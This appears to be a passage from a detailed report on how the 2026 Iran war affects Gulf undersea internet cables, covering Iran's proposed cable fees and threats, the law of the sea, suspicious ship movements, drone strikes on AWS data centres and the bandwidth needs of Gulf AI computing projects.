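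Cable damage in Hormuz would not stop India's internet service. SubTel Forum reports that India has 17 undersea cables at 14 landing stations on its west and east coasts. Bharti Airtel, one of the country's largest operators, said none of its cables pass directly through the strait, according to RNA Media. FALCON, Gulf Bridge and TGN-Gulf connect India to the Gulf, but India can reach the rest of the world without them.

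The Red Sea is a more serious concern. Khaleej Times' *India's internet at risk* (2026) says that 60% of India's internet traffic uses the route from Mumbai towards Europe. That route does not enter the Gulf. When four Red Sea cables failed in September 2025, India's connections to Europe slowed but did not stop. Delays between India's main cities and London or Frankfurt rose by 20 to 30%, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre.

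The estimate is also implausibly large. Al Habtoor Research Centre values India's technology and outsourcing industry at about $270 billion. If that is its yearly revenue, the industry earns about $740 million per calendar day, or $1.08 billion per working day, assuming 250 working days a year. A loss of $920 million would mean that nearly all its work stopped for a day and that companies never made up any of it.

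The centre's own estimate for India is much lower, about $185 million a day. The centre seems to have used the same rule as for the Gulf states, that a highly connected economy loses 1.9% of its daily GDP during a severe or complete internet disruption. Dividing $185 million by 1.9% gives a daily GDP of about $9.7 billion, or $3.6 trillion a year, close to the size of India's economy a few years ago. By the same rule, a loss of $920 million would require a daily GDP of $48 billion, roughly five times as much.

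The centre's loss estimates for Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain add up to about $128 million a day, although it calls them conservative and says elsewhere that losses would reach hundreds of millions. These countries depend on the strait much more than India does, so it would be strange if India lost seven times as much as all six combined.

Even $185 million is too high an estimate for a failure limited to Hormuz, because it is based on a severe disruption across all of India. The loss would come mainly from slower or interrupted connections between India and the Gulf. Some companies would lose business, and Indian workers in the Gulf might have trouble sending money home. They send more than $30 billion a year, or about $80 million a day, but most of that money would be delayed rather than lost.

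## Iran's demand for fees and its threats to cut cables

Iran developed its demand for cable fees over about four weeks in spring 2026. By October, Iranian officials were threatening to destroy the cables instead.

### From a map to a demand

On 22 April Tasnim, a news agency close to the IRGC, published an article that mapped the cables, landing stations and data centres around the Gulf and argued that the Arab states depend on undersea cables far more than Iran does. Iran International's *IRGC-linked media hints at threat to Persian Gulf undersea internet cables* (2026) called the article a thinly veiled warning. The following week Maccioni (2026) wrote for Reuters that Iran had warned about the cables' vulnerability. Maccioni was probably referring to Tasnim's article, in which case the warning came from a news agency and not from the government.

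On 9 May Tasnim proposed three steps, according to Iran International's *IRGC-linked media calls for fees on Hormuz undersea internet cables* (2026):

- Foreign companies would pay for a licence and renew it every year.
- Large technology companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would have to operate under Iranian law.
- Iranian companies would have the exclusive right to maintain and repair the cables.

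Fars, another agency close to the IRGC, published a similar plan with permits and tolls. Kamiar reports in *Iran eyes fees on Hormuz internet cables as new lever* that both agencies also suggested Iran could monitor the data in the cables.

Ebrahim Zolfaghari, the military spokesman, wrote on X the same day that Iran would "impose fees on internet cables". He did not say who would pay. Dawn's *How IRGC’s ‘permit’ threats may impact submarine cables in Hormuz?* (2026) pointed out that Iran could mean the companies that lay the cables, own them, operate them or use them. Hossein Ali Hajideligani, a senior member of parliament, wanted annual payments from countries, according to Iran International's *Iran lawmaker calls for annual fees on fiber-optic cables crossing Hormuz* (2026). No later official statement went further than Zolfaghari's. On 18 May the IRGC wrote only that Iran "could declare"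 all cables through the strait subject to permits, according to The Express Tribune's *Tehran moves to tighten Hormuz chokehold*.

The technology companies were an odd target because the main systems in service through the strait belong to telecoms and cable companies. Salem and Tamimi note in *Iran eyes a new source of power* that some of the technology companies have invested in cables there, but Meta's project, 2Africa, is unfinished. Tasnim probably named the technology companies because they are rich and American.

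### How much money was at stake

Tasnim claimed that the cables in the strait carry more than $10 trillion in financial transactions a day. That figure is a common estimate for all the world's undersea cables, but less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through Hormuz. Hajideligani spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars a day. Neither figure is a useful basis for a fee, because cable owners earn money for carrying data, regardless of the value of the payments it contains.

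Fars gave a more modest estimate, saying that a disruption of a few days would cost the regional and global economy tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Mostafa Taheri, a member of parliament's industries commission, said transit fees could bring in up to $15 billion. That figure is implausible for cables alone, since it is nearly five times the value of all the undersea cables that entered service worldwide in 2025. Tasnim itself put Egypt's income from cables, which follow a much busier route, at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

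The figure makes more sense for tolls on ships. Before the war about 135 ships crossed the strait each day, or roughly 49,000 a year, so an average toll of about $300,000 would raise $15 billion. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that Iran was charging ships up to $2 million before the American blockade began in April. Taheri may have been counting both ships and cables, or only ships. Kamiar's article does not break the figure down.

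### Whether the fee became law

No cable fee seems to have become law by early December 2026, and there is no public report of a cable owner paying one. Iran did create rules and charges for the strait, but wrote them for ships.

Iran announced a new body to manage the waterway on 18 May. A month later the Persian Gulf Strait Authority, presumably the same body, told ships to apply at least 48 hours ahead and to obtain permits and insurance, according to IANS's *Iran introduces permit, registration rules for ships transiting Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A bill on the strait followed:

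- **13 July:** Lawmakers introduced the bill, according to Xinhua's *Iranian parliamentary committee approves Hormuz Strait security action plan* (2026).
- **6 August:** A member of parliament's presiding board described the draft. It would ban ships belonging to the United States, Israel and other hostile countries, and any cargo connected with Israel, according to Sputnik Iran's *جزئیات طرح راهبردی مدیریت تنگه هرمز در مجلس ایران* (2026). Press TV's *Iran parliament weighs bill to regulate transit through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) also listed navigation fees, compensation and penalties.
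- **9 August:** IRNA, the state news agency, reported that the national security committee had approved the outline.
- **23 August:** The committee approved the clause on fees, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iranian MPs advance plan to charge Hormuz ships*.
- **22 September:** Press TV's *Iran parliamentary commission approves penalties for violators of Hormuz laws* (2026) reported that the committee had approved penalties for ships.

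None of these reports mentions cables. These were also committee decisions, and the full parliament does not appear to have passed the bill since.

The fee clause covers services to ships, such as navigation, insurance, safety and refuelling. Iran seems to have chosen this wording because a state may legally charge a passing ship for a service but not for the passage itself. In *No tolls, just fees*, Stephen N R described a legal debate in June over the same distinction. The clause would be hard to extend to a cable, which needs no navigation or fuel.

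The bill could still affect cable work because its rules for ships would also cover cable ships. If Iran enforced them, a ship on its way to finish Pearls might need an Iranian permit to enter the Gulf, even if it only worked in Arab waters. That would be a more direct obstacle for ASN than a fee on the cable.

### What the law of the sea allows

Under the main treaty, the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a coastal state's power over a cable depends mostly on how far the cable is from shore.

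| Where | Foreign ships | Foreign cables |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | May pass if they do no harm | Need the coastal state's consent |
| Territorial sea inside an international strait | Have a stronger right of passage, which the state may not suspend | Need the coastal state's consent |
| Continental shelf beyond the territorial sea | May sail freely | Any state may lay and maintain them |

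A state has sovereignty over the water, the seabed and the ground beneath it in its territorial sea. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through these waters, but there is no equivalent right to lay cables. Article 79 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea preserves the coastal state's power to set conditions for cables that enter its territorial sea. Many states use this power to charge for permits or for the use of the seabed.

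The continental shelf is the seabed further out, extending at least 200 nautical miles, or to a neighbour's boundary if that is closer, as it is throughout the Gulf. Article 79 entitles every state to lay cables on the shelf, and the coastal state may not impede their laying or maintenance, except through reasonable measures for purposes such as developing its oil and gas. It has no right to a fee just because a cable crosses its shelf. Takshashila Institution's *IRGC's Proposed Fee Regime on Subsea Cables* reaches the same conclusion under customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

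In a strait used for international navigation, ships and aircraft also have a right of "transit passage". The bordering states may neither suspend this right nor charge for it, as the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The Hormuz crisis* explains. But the right covers only travel through the strait, not cables lying on the seabed, and Article 34 preserves the bordering states' sovereignty over the seabed. For cables, the narrow part of Hormuz is therefore ordinary territorial sea, divided between Iran and Oman.

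### What follows from Iran not ratifying the convention

Iran signed UNCLOS but never ratified it, so the convention does not bind Iran as a treaty. Salem and Tamimi report that lawyers still regard it as binding on Iran as customary law.

This matters less for cables than for ships. Lawyers disagree about whether transit passage has become customary law, and Iran has long taken a restrictive view of transit rights, as Politis' *Iran's New Undersea Threat* notes. A state's sovereignty over its territorial seabed and the freedom to lay cables beyond it are both older than UNCLOS and much less controversial.

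Iran has an argument for refusing cables on its continental shelf. When it signed the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, it reserved the right to do so. It never ratified the convention, but a state that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming can sometimes escape the rule. Even if this argument succeeded, it would apply only to Iran's shelf, and the cables in the narrow part of the strait lie in territorial waters.

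### Iran's argument at its strongest

Tasnim's first argument, based on Article 34, was that the rights of ships do not reduce Iran's rights over the seabed beneath them. It concluded that a cable without Iran's authorisation was "occupying Iranian soil underwater", as quoted by RFE/RL.

The convention supports this argument in two other ways. It forbids states to charge ships merely for passing through the territorial sea, but has no similar ban on fees for cables. It also requires archipelagic states, such as Indonesia, to respect existing cables that cross their waters without landing, but its rules for an ordinary territorial sea include no such duty.

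Practice in other countries also gives Iran's demand some support. Egypt earns a large income from cables between Europe and Asia, and both of Yemen's rival authorities insisted on approving repairs in 2024. Iran can reasonably ask why it should not require permits if those governments can.

Much of this is correct. Irini Papanicolopulu, a professor of international law at SOAS University of London, told Salem and Tamimi that any state can decide whether new cables may enter its territorial sea, and on what conditions.

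### Why the argument fails for most cables

Some of the published replies are weak. RFE/RL cites Article 79's freedom to lay cables against Tasnim, but that freedom applies to the continental shelf, which begins where the territorial sea ends. Eric Lavault, a former French naval officer quoted by Dawn, relies on the rules for the exclusive economic zone, which begins at the same line. Kamiar writes that transit passage protects communications, but it covers only ships and aircraft.

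A much stronger objection to Iran's demand is that the cables cross the strait in Omani waters, apart from FALCON and Gulf Bridge, the two systems that also land in Iran. Where two coasts are less than 24 nautical miles apart, neither state may normally extend its territorial sea past the midpoint, and Iran and Oman agreed on a seabed boundary in 1974. RFE/RL says the two countries' claims overlap entirely, which would put every cable in waters that Iran claims, but this is hard to reconcile with the 1974 agreement. The IRGC likewise concluded that all the cables in the strait could need Iranian permits, although the sovereignty it cited covers only Iran's own seabed.

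Whether Iran can lawfully charge FALCON and Gulf Bridge depends on their contracts. According to Papanicolopulu, Iran has to honour the terms it agreed when the companies laid the cables. Those terms are not public, so it is unclear whether they allow a new annual fee. Apart from these two cables, Iran could lawfully charge only new ones whose owners chose to route them through its waters. Owners were already avoiding Iranian waters, and the proposal gave them another reason to do so.

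The comparison with Egypt is also poor. Isik Mater, director of research at the internet monitoring group NetBlocks, told RFE/RL that Egypt licenses landings and transit on its own territory, under agreements that companies entered willingly. In return, the companies get a land crossing and a connection. Iran would charge most cable owners for a route it does not provide.

Iran's demand that technology companies operate under Iranian law goes well beyond any power it has over the seabed. A state can regulate a cable in its waters, but that doesn't give it authority over the owner's business elsewhere. Mater considered the demand the proposal's "biggest red flag" because Iran typically controls and monitors communications under its own law.

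### Sanctions and enforcement

American sanctions would give even a cable owner that accepted Iran's legal argument good reason not to pay. US companies are not allowed to make such payments to Iran, and foreign companies that paid the IRGC could face secondary sanctions, which can cut them off from American banks and customers.

Some ships have already paid Iran despite US sanctions, according to Max Meizlish of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran. In Iran International's *Hormuz traffic rises despite US blockade* (2026), he said he feared that others would follow if Washington did not enforce the sanctions. Paying would be harder for a cable consortium than for a shipowner, who may need only one passage and can pay through an intermediary. The consortium would owe the fee every year, and its members include large public companies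 that would have to account for it.

Iran also has no ordinary way to collect the fees. Takshashila Institution points out that Iran does not control the landing stations at the ends of most of these cables, so it cannot block the traffic of a customer that refuses to pay. It can only threaten the cables or the ships that repair them, which is why Mater compared the demand to a "protection" fee. Windward later wrote that the IRGC had demanded "protection fees", but the term seems to have come from Iran's critics. Tasnim and Fars wrote of licences, permits and tolls.

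### The threats of October

In October, Iranian officials went from demanding payment to threatening the cables themselves. On October 21, Yadollah Javani, the IRGC's deputy head of political affairs, said that Iran could target seven major internet cables beneath the strait if Iranian infrastructure were attacked. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack undersea cables in the Strait of Hormuz* quotes an IRGC spokesman, probably Javani, as calling the cables "legitimate new targets" in a possible "third phase" of the war.

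Two days later Reuters reported that Iran had drawn up detailed plans to attack undersea cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel attacked it again. In The Straits Times' version, the sources are two senior Iranian security officials who spoke anonymously. One said Iran would also try to prolong the disruption by preventing repairs. The other said the Gulf states should blame Washington for any damage.

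The Reuters story is good evidence that Iranian officials wanted people to believe in such plans, but weaker evidence of what the plans contain. The officials did not say where or how Iran would act, and Reuters did not report seeing any documents. Iran's foreign ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions.

An AI-generated video of cable attacks and failing banks in the Gulf states then circulated on accounts linked to Iran. CircleID's *Iran Escalates Threats Against Gulf Undersea Internet Cables* says that the video is not evidence of a real attack and that nobody has established who authorised it.

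Even a valid claim to fees would give Iran no right to destroy the cables. The San Remo Manual, legal experts' 1994 summary of the law of war at sea, tells countries at war to avoid damaging cables that do not exclusively serve them. The Hormuz cables carry civilian traffic for many countries and lie mainly in the waters of Oman, which is not a party to the war. The manual is not a treaty, but Iran would find it difficult to justify attacking all of the cables.

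### What the ships in the Gulf of Oman did

On 6 November the Financial Times reported that at least four ships linked to Iran had lingered over cables in the Gulf of Oman. The information came from Windward, which combined ship-tracking signals with satellite images. Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) gives the details:

- A small Iranian fishing boat stayed over the Europe India Gateway and Transworld cables from 21 to 26 October.
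- Three tankers under US sanctions slowed down over several cable routes, including 2Africa and FALCON. Two of the tankers were empty.
- One of the three, the Celestial Sea, circled over the 2Africa route for about four hours on 14 October. It switched off its tracking system the next day, between 2Africa and another cable. Four days later it turned again over the cable route and then anchored off Shinas in northern Oman.
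- All four vessels switched off their trackers at some point during the month.

Windward concluded that the ships' positions and movements fitted either mapping the cables or preparing to sabotage them. Nobody has published evidence of what the crews were doing, of equipment in the water or of orders from Tehran. The Celestial Sea's owner did not respond to the Financial Times.

Much of this could have explanations unrelated to cables. Fishing boats often stay in one place, and empty tankers wait for cargo. Tankers under sanctions regularly switch off their trackers to hide where they load oil. The US Navy was also blockading Iran, which gave such ships another reason to turn back or hide. Interference with satellite navigation was common in the region and can make a ship appear to sail in circles, although the satellite images should have helped Windward rule this out.

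Windward's best reply is that the four ships behaved differently from others nearby. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables*, Windward compared them with commercial ships waiting for oil and found that the four changed their movements only when they reached particular cable corridors. That is suspicious, especially since three tankers did so in the same month.

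But several cables cross the Gulf of Oman, and anyone who searches the tracks of hundreds of ships for odd turns near a cable will probably find some. A stronger test would measure how often similar tankers slow down, circle and disappear from ship tracking where there is no cable, but neither Ynet nor The Jerusalem Post gives that figure. Windward's mistaken account of the repair halt in May is another reason for caution.

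The choice of cables also doesn't show whether the ships were preparing for an attack. 2Africa's Gulf branch is unfinished, so damage to it would disrupt far less traffic than damage to a working cable. Europe India Gateway and Transworld carry traffic outside the Strait of Hormuz, but Javani had threatened only cables beneath the strait. If the ships were preparing for an attack, Iran was considering more targets than he had named, including cables that help the UAE avoid Hormuz.

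No operator seems to have reported damage that matches these movements. Pakistan's link to Sea-Me-We 5 failed in November, but nobody appears to have connected that fault with the four ships. The movements justify closer surveillance and perhaps a cable inspection, but they do not show that Iran has begun an operation against the cables.

### Deterrence or intent

Iran's threats suited deterrence because officials made them publicly and tied them to any new attack on Iran. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute in Washington told Reuters that Tehran wanted Gulf governments and company executives to worry about their investments and put pressure on President Trump. Dina Esfandiary of Bloomberg Economics had similarly said in May that she thought Iran wanted to make the cost to the global economy so high that nobody would dare attack it again.

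Iran would also lose its bargaining power over the cables once it had cut them. Scientific American notes that the cables lie so close together that an attack could damage those serving Iran's own networks. The government may not be very concerned about that damage, since it had kept the country under an internet blackout for 76 days by mid-May, according to NetBlocks.

Iran's record in this war is the main evidence that it meant its threats to cut cables. The IRGC announced that it would close the strait and then fired on ships that tried to use it. Iranian strikes also hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, so Iran was clearly willing to attack commercial technology. The talk of preventing repairs suggests that somebody had thought about how to make an attack effective, though armed forces plan many operations that they never carry out.

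The two readings are compatible, since a threat deters only if Iran might act on it. Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy officer, told Iran International in May that he expected a middle course, in which Tehran would create uncertainty, watch how markets, companies and insurers reacted, and then adjust. The move from a map in April to fees in May and attack plans in October fits this fairly well, although it could also reflect different officials and news agencies competing to sound tough.

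Limited American strikes in November did not set off the response that Iran had threatened. American forces struck Qeshm Island early in the month, less than three weeks after Javani's warning. Iran hit the Omani island of Didamar on 8 November, but there is no public report that it attacked a cable. Iran may not have counted the strike on Qeshm as the kind of attack that Javani and the unnamed officials had meant, or it may have preferred to keep the threat in reserve.

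A deliberate attack on the cables seems unlikely while the fighting stays at its autumn level. It would become much more likely if the United States and Israel resumed a large bombing campaign, particularly against Iranian power stations or communications. Being in Omani waters would do little to protect the cables. In August, Iran was negotiating with Oman over a new shipping route, according to Xinhua, but the strike on Didamar suggests that good relations with Oman would not restrain Iran for long.

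Iranian officials do not seem to have withdrawn the threats by early December. The threats already matter to the companies that would have to finish Pearls, because insurers must now consider that senior officials have spoken of preventing repairs as a goal in any new war.

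## The strikes on Amazon's data centres and what Gulf computing needs from cables

Nearly eight months before the IRGC threatened the cables, Iranian drones damaged data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. Banks and apps across the Gulf stopped working, and some customers have permanently lost data. The strikes also cast doubt on the Gulf states' plans to sell artificial intelligence (AI) computing to the world, and some analysts think the stalled cables threaten those plans too.

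### The damage and the slow recovery

AWS groups its data centres into regions, including one in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and divides each region into availability zones. The zones are separate sites close enough together to back each other up. If a fire or a power cut stops one zone, customers who have spread their systems across several zones can keep them running in the others.

At about 16:30 in Dubai on 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. The fire department cut the power, including the generators. Problems in Bahrain began the next morning, and AWS first called them a localised power issue. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's Bahrain notices, shows that the company attributed the damage to drones early on 3 March. Drones had directly struck two facilities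 in the UAE, and another had come down near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services failed because they depended on the other two. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists the customers that reported problems, including three large Emirati banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and the taxi and food delivery app Careem.

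AWS initially expected the Bahrain repairs to take "at least a day". The outage went on much longer:

- **3 March:** AWS advised customers to back up their data and consider moving to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia. Later that day it stopped posting detailed public updates on Bahrain and began contacting affected customers directly.
- **Late March:** Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again. AWS did not confirm direct damage, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).
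- **1 April:** MongoDB, a database company that runs its service partly on AWS, reported that its customers' systems in Bahrain had stopped working and could not move elsewhere (MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026)).
- **30 April:** AWS said the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications and would need several months to recover. It had suspended billing, according to the notice in Mobile Europe. The status page listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE, as Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported.
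- **15 September:** AWS said it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones.

Neither region seems to have returned to normal service by early December. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE but has promised no further news on Bahrain until early 2027, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, but MongoDB's log shows the region still out of service in June.

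Conditions in the UAE region may also have worsened after March. AWS first said the third zone was operating normally, but its September notice, reproduced in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, lists that zone as affected. AWS does not explain the change in the notice.

AWS has not disclosed how much data it lost or how many customers lost data, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain*. Most customers were able to restart elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach. Banks, hospitals and government agencies that had to keep their data inside the country were probably the worst off. Christian points out that they could not legally move it to a working region abroad, so they had to wait for repairs.

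The backup zones failed because they were separate enough to survive an ordinary accident, but not a war that reached all of them. A second cable through Hormuz offers limited protection for much the same reason.

### Iran's list of targets

The IRGC claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The news agency Fars said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to establish what role such centres play in military and intelligence work. The US military runs some systems on AWS (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Nobody has shown publicly that the strikes interrupted any of these systems, and AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim.

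Iran's claim that it hit the data centres deliberately is believable. Drones struck two Amazon facilities within a short time, which is unlikely to have happened by accident.

By mid-March Iran had threatened seven American technology firms. On 31 March the IRGC called 18 technology companies "legitimate targets", including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia and Oracle, according to Invezz's *Iran tensions expose fragility of Gulf’s Big Tech infrastructure bet* (2026). Drones had by then disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region twice, so Iran was extending a threat it had partly carried out.

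### Why the cable pause is a different problem

The same war led to both the strikes and the cable pause. The strikes destroyed capacity that people were using, and Careem's customers noticed the same day. The pause delayed new capacity, but no one lost a connection when ASN stopped work on Pearls, because most of the branch had never carried traffic.

Iran chose to attack Amazon's data centres, whereas the cable work paused because a contractor chose to keep its ship out of danger. Cable work could therefore remain paused even if Iran stopped attacking data centres, as long as ships still faced mines or missiles. Finishing 2Africa Pearls would not have kept the data centres running, because they failed from fire, water and a lack of power.

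The strikes probably made the Gulf more dependent on its working cables. When an Emirati company moves its systems from Dubai to Frankfurt or Mumbai, data that used to stay in the country has to cross a border every time a customer opens the app. Companies that moved also needed those cables to copy their data out. Amazon said a large number of its Bahrain customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world.

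### How much bandwidth AI needs

Most of the data traffic in an AI data centre stays inside it. While training a model, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data over short links within a building or campus. Long-distance cables carry what goes in and out, such as training data, finished models and backups, and later users' questions and the model's answers.

The following two illustrations use round numbers, not measurements from any Gulf data centre.

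**Illustration 1: text for a million people.** AI models write in tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long in English. Suppose a million people are receiving answers at the same moment, each at 100 tokens a second, and each token takes up 4 bytes:

1,000,000 × 100 × 4 bytes = 400 million bytes a second, or 3.2 Gbit/s

One fibre pair on 2Africa's western trunk can carry more than 6,500 times the estimated 3.2 Gbit/s. The actual traffic would be higher than this estimate because each message also contains addresses, formatting and encryption. But even if these overheads multiplied the traffic by 100, it would use only about 1.5% of the pair's capacity.

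**Illustration 2: moving a petabyte.** A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or 8 million gigabits. Over a link of 100 Gbit/s:

8,000,000 ÷ 100 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

This assumes that the link runs at full speed throughout. A company moving a petabyte of training data to the Gulf could easily wait a day, but one trying to move its data out might not have the time. At the same speed, 100 petabytes would take three months, and the Bahrain region went completely offline about a month after the first strike. A customer with that much data would have needed several links, or a copy abroad before the war.

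Text needs the least cable capacity. A million people watching high-definition video at 5 Mbit/s each would need 5 Tbit/s, about a quarter of the same fibre pair's capacity. Gulf data centres would need far more capacity if they sold AI-generated video to other countries, or if foreign customers constantly sent them large files.

Even then, bandwidth would be a small part of the cost. At the $40,000 a month operators were paying for 100 Gbit/s on East African routes, ten such links would cost $4.8 million a year. Prices in the Gulf may be quite different, but Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, puts the cost of building one gigawatt of AI computing (the industry measures AI data centres by the electricity they use) at $30 billion to $50 billion. An investor spending that much is unlikely to abandon a project because bandwidth is expensive.

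### Delay, reliability and confidence

Soliman, who works at the Middle East Institute in Washington, considers location one of the Gulf's main advantages. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the east coast of the United States. These figures are plausible, since light in a fibre needs about 20 milliseconds for a round trip of 2,000 km each way, and cables are longer than the straight-line distance.

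How much an extra 150 milliseconds matters depends on the service. Someone asking a chatbot a question would barely notice it, because the delay comes once, at the start, and the model often takes longer to begin answering. The delay matters more in a spoken conversation. It also adds up when an AI agent has to query a distant database repeatedly. A hundred queries in a row would take 15 seconds longer.

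The comparison with Virginia also overstates the Gulf's advantage. An Indian company that wants fast responses can use a data centre in Mumbai, which is closer than the Gulf and outside the war. The Gulf therefore has to beat Mumbai on price or available capacity, which cheap electricity may let it do.

Reliability is a stronger reason to want more cables. When a cable fails, rerouted traffic usually takes a longer path, so a service that the Gulf sold on its speed could lose that advantage while staying online.

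Steptoe argues that the ability to export computing is "completely dependent" on the Gulf's undersea cables, both for the connection and for customers' confidence. The claim is too strong if it refers to the cables in Hormuz. The largest planned campus is in Abu Dhabi, and both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have cables outside the strait, so the argument fits Qatar much better.

Confidence in the region may be harder to restore than its cables. Mostafa Ahmed of Al Habtoor Research Centre expects the area's reputation as a precarious bottleneck to last, according to Startmag. Steffen Hertog, an expert on Gulf economies quoted by Semafor, thinks most investors outside the energy industry had underpriced the risk before the war. If he is right, some of their caution comes from correcting that mistake and would not disappear with a ceasefire.

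### Do the stalled cables put the AI plans in question?

In the June Financial Times report, which Startmag summarises, the energy and geopolitical analyst Masha Kotkin says the stalled cables "call into question the ambitions of these countries". The reasoning is that even a powerful data centre can be isolated or underused without good links to its customers. Stalled projects may also put off investors who have not yet committed.

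Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, chief executive of the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo, takes the opposite view. More and more governments and companies want their data and AI systems to stay within their own borders, which requires data centres there. Local demand is "more than sufficient to drive significant growth", he told Hancock (2026) in *The Gulf’s AI boom is driving the race to control the data*.

Fakhroo's company, Ooredoo, is investing more than $500 million in its own Gulf cable and owns a data centre company, Syntys. A seller of cable capacity might be expected to stress how much data centres need cables, and Fakhroo didn't, which makes his claim slightly more credible. But he also has good reason to say that demand is strong, because Ooredoo owns data centres.

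The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern data centres of very different sizes. Syntys aims for 120 megawatts by 2030, while the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together aim for 8 to 10 gigawatts, around 70 to 80 times as much. Local banks, ministries and hospitals could plausibly fill 120 megawatts, but they could not fill the UAE's planned 5-gigawatt campus, so it makes sense only if foreign customers use most of it. The campus would use about 450 watts around the clock for each of the country's roughly 11 million residents.

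Those customers need different things from cables. The stalled cables would hardly affect a foreign company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi, because it could wait out a few days of slow connection before sending the finished model home. A company answering questions from millions of people in India would need a dependable connection at all times. Kotkin's warning applies mainly to the second kind of company.

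The rules that create the local demand Fakhroo describes also have a drawback, as AWS customers found in March. Christian thinks governments may eventually have to let companies keep backups abroad. That would make local data centres safer to use and would also send more data through the cables.

### What companies did in 2026

Some projects went ahead. Qatar has the most to lose from the cable delays, but by May the investment firm Brookfield had confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with the country's sovereign wealth fund would continue, according to Soliman. In July Meeza, a Qatari developer, finished an expansion for a large cloud company nine months early, though it was only 4 megawatts and had presumably been started before the war. EnterpriseAM wrote in May that investors and technology companies were still committed to more than $80 billion of data centres in the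 region.

American companies said less. The Next Web reports that Amazon pointed to its cloud chief's "excitement" about long-term investment in the region, while Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Soliman describes some American firms as waiting to see what happens, although his industry sources expected work to speed up again once the outlook was clearer.

Amazon is rebuilding in the UAE and says it will stay in Bahrain, but for months it urged customers to leave both regions, and most have. Companies that paid to move to Europe may not pay to move back.

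Neither Soliman in May nor Hancock in August reported that the war had led anyone to cancel a large Gulf data centre. However, some companies may have quietly decided not to build, which they would have no reason to announce. Delays would also be weak evidence of the war's effect, because The Next Web notes that chips and memory are scarce worldwide, and this could slow a Gulf project regardless of Iran. The same shortage gives companies a reason to stay, because they would struggle to find as much power and computing elsewhere.

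On this evidence the stalled cables have not stopped the AI plans and are probably not the main threat to them. The largest projects will take years to fill. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has set its target of 1.9 gigawatts for 2030, and Pearls could well be open by then. A delay of a year or two would matter little to a campus still under construction, but a good deal if it lasted until the campus needed foreign customers.

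Another attack could do much more harm. Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and about 95% of them had failed to reach a target, according to Soliman, who concludes that defending data centres is feasible. But about 400 got through, and only a few of those put two AWS regions out of service. Data centres are also large and cannot move, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that destroying some of a data centre's cooling equipment can be enough to shut it down. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE has considered building data centres underground. This would protect the computers but add to the cost.

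Winston Ma, an AI investor and professor at New York University, expects the big American cloud companies to spread their data centres more widely. In The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, he said Gulf funds can pay for the buildings and the power, but without long-term commitments from those companies the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Such commitments would be much better evidence of confidence than announcements by Gulf governments, which have strong political reasons to keep building.

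## Other new routes, some halted with Meta's and some that avoid the Gulf

The war also held up cables meant to bypass the Red Sea. Because the Houthis had made it hard to build in the southern Red Sea, several companies planned to send data between Asia and Europe through the Gulf and then overland. Insurance Journal reported in November 2025 that the industry had once thought such routes too costly and indirect. Three such projects need a cable ship to work in the Gulf. Other companies plan land routes across Saudi Arabia and Syria, and Meta has announced a cable that avoids the Middle East.

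### Sea-Me-We 6

Sea-Me-We 6 is a 21,700 km cable from Singapore to Marseille with 17 landing points, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Telecom Egypt and SubCom Complete Dual Landings for SEA-ME-WE-6 Subsea Cable*. A consortium of telecoms companies, including Orange, Singtel, Bharti Airtel and Telecom Egypt, owns it. The American contractor SubCom is building it for about $600 million, and the main line should carry more than 100 Tbit/s.

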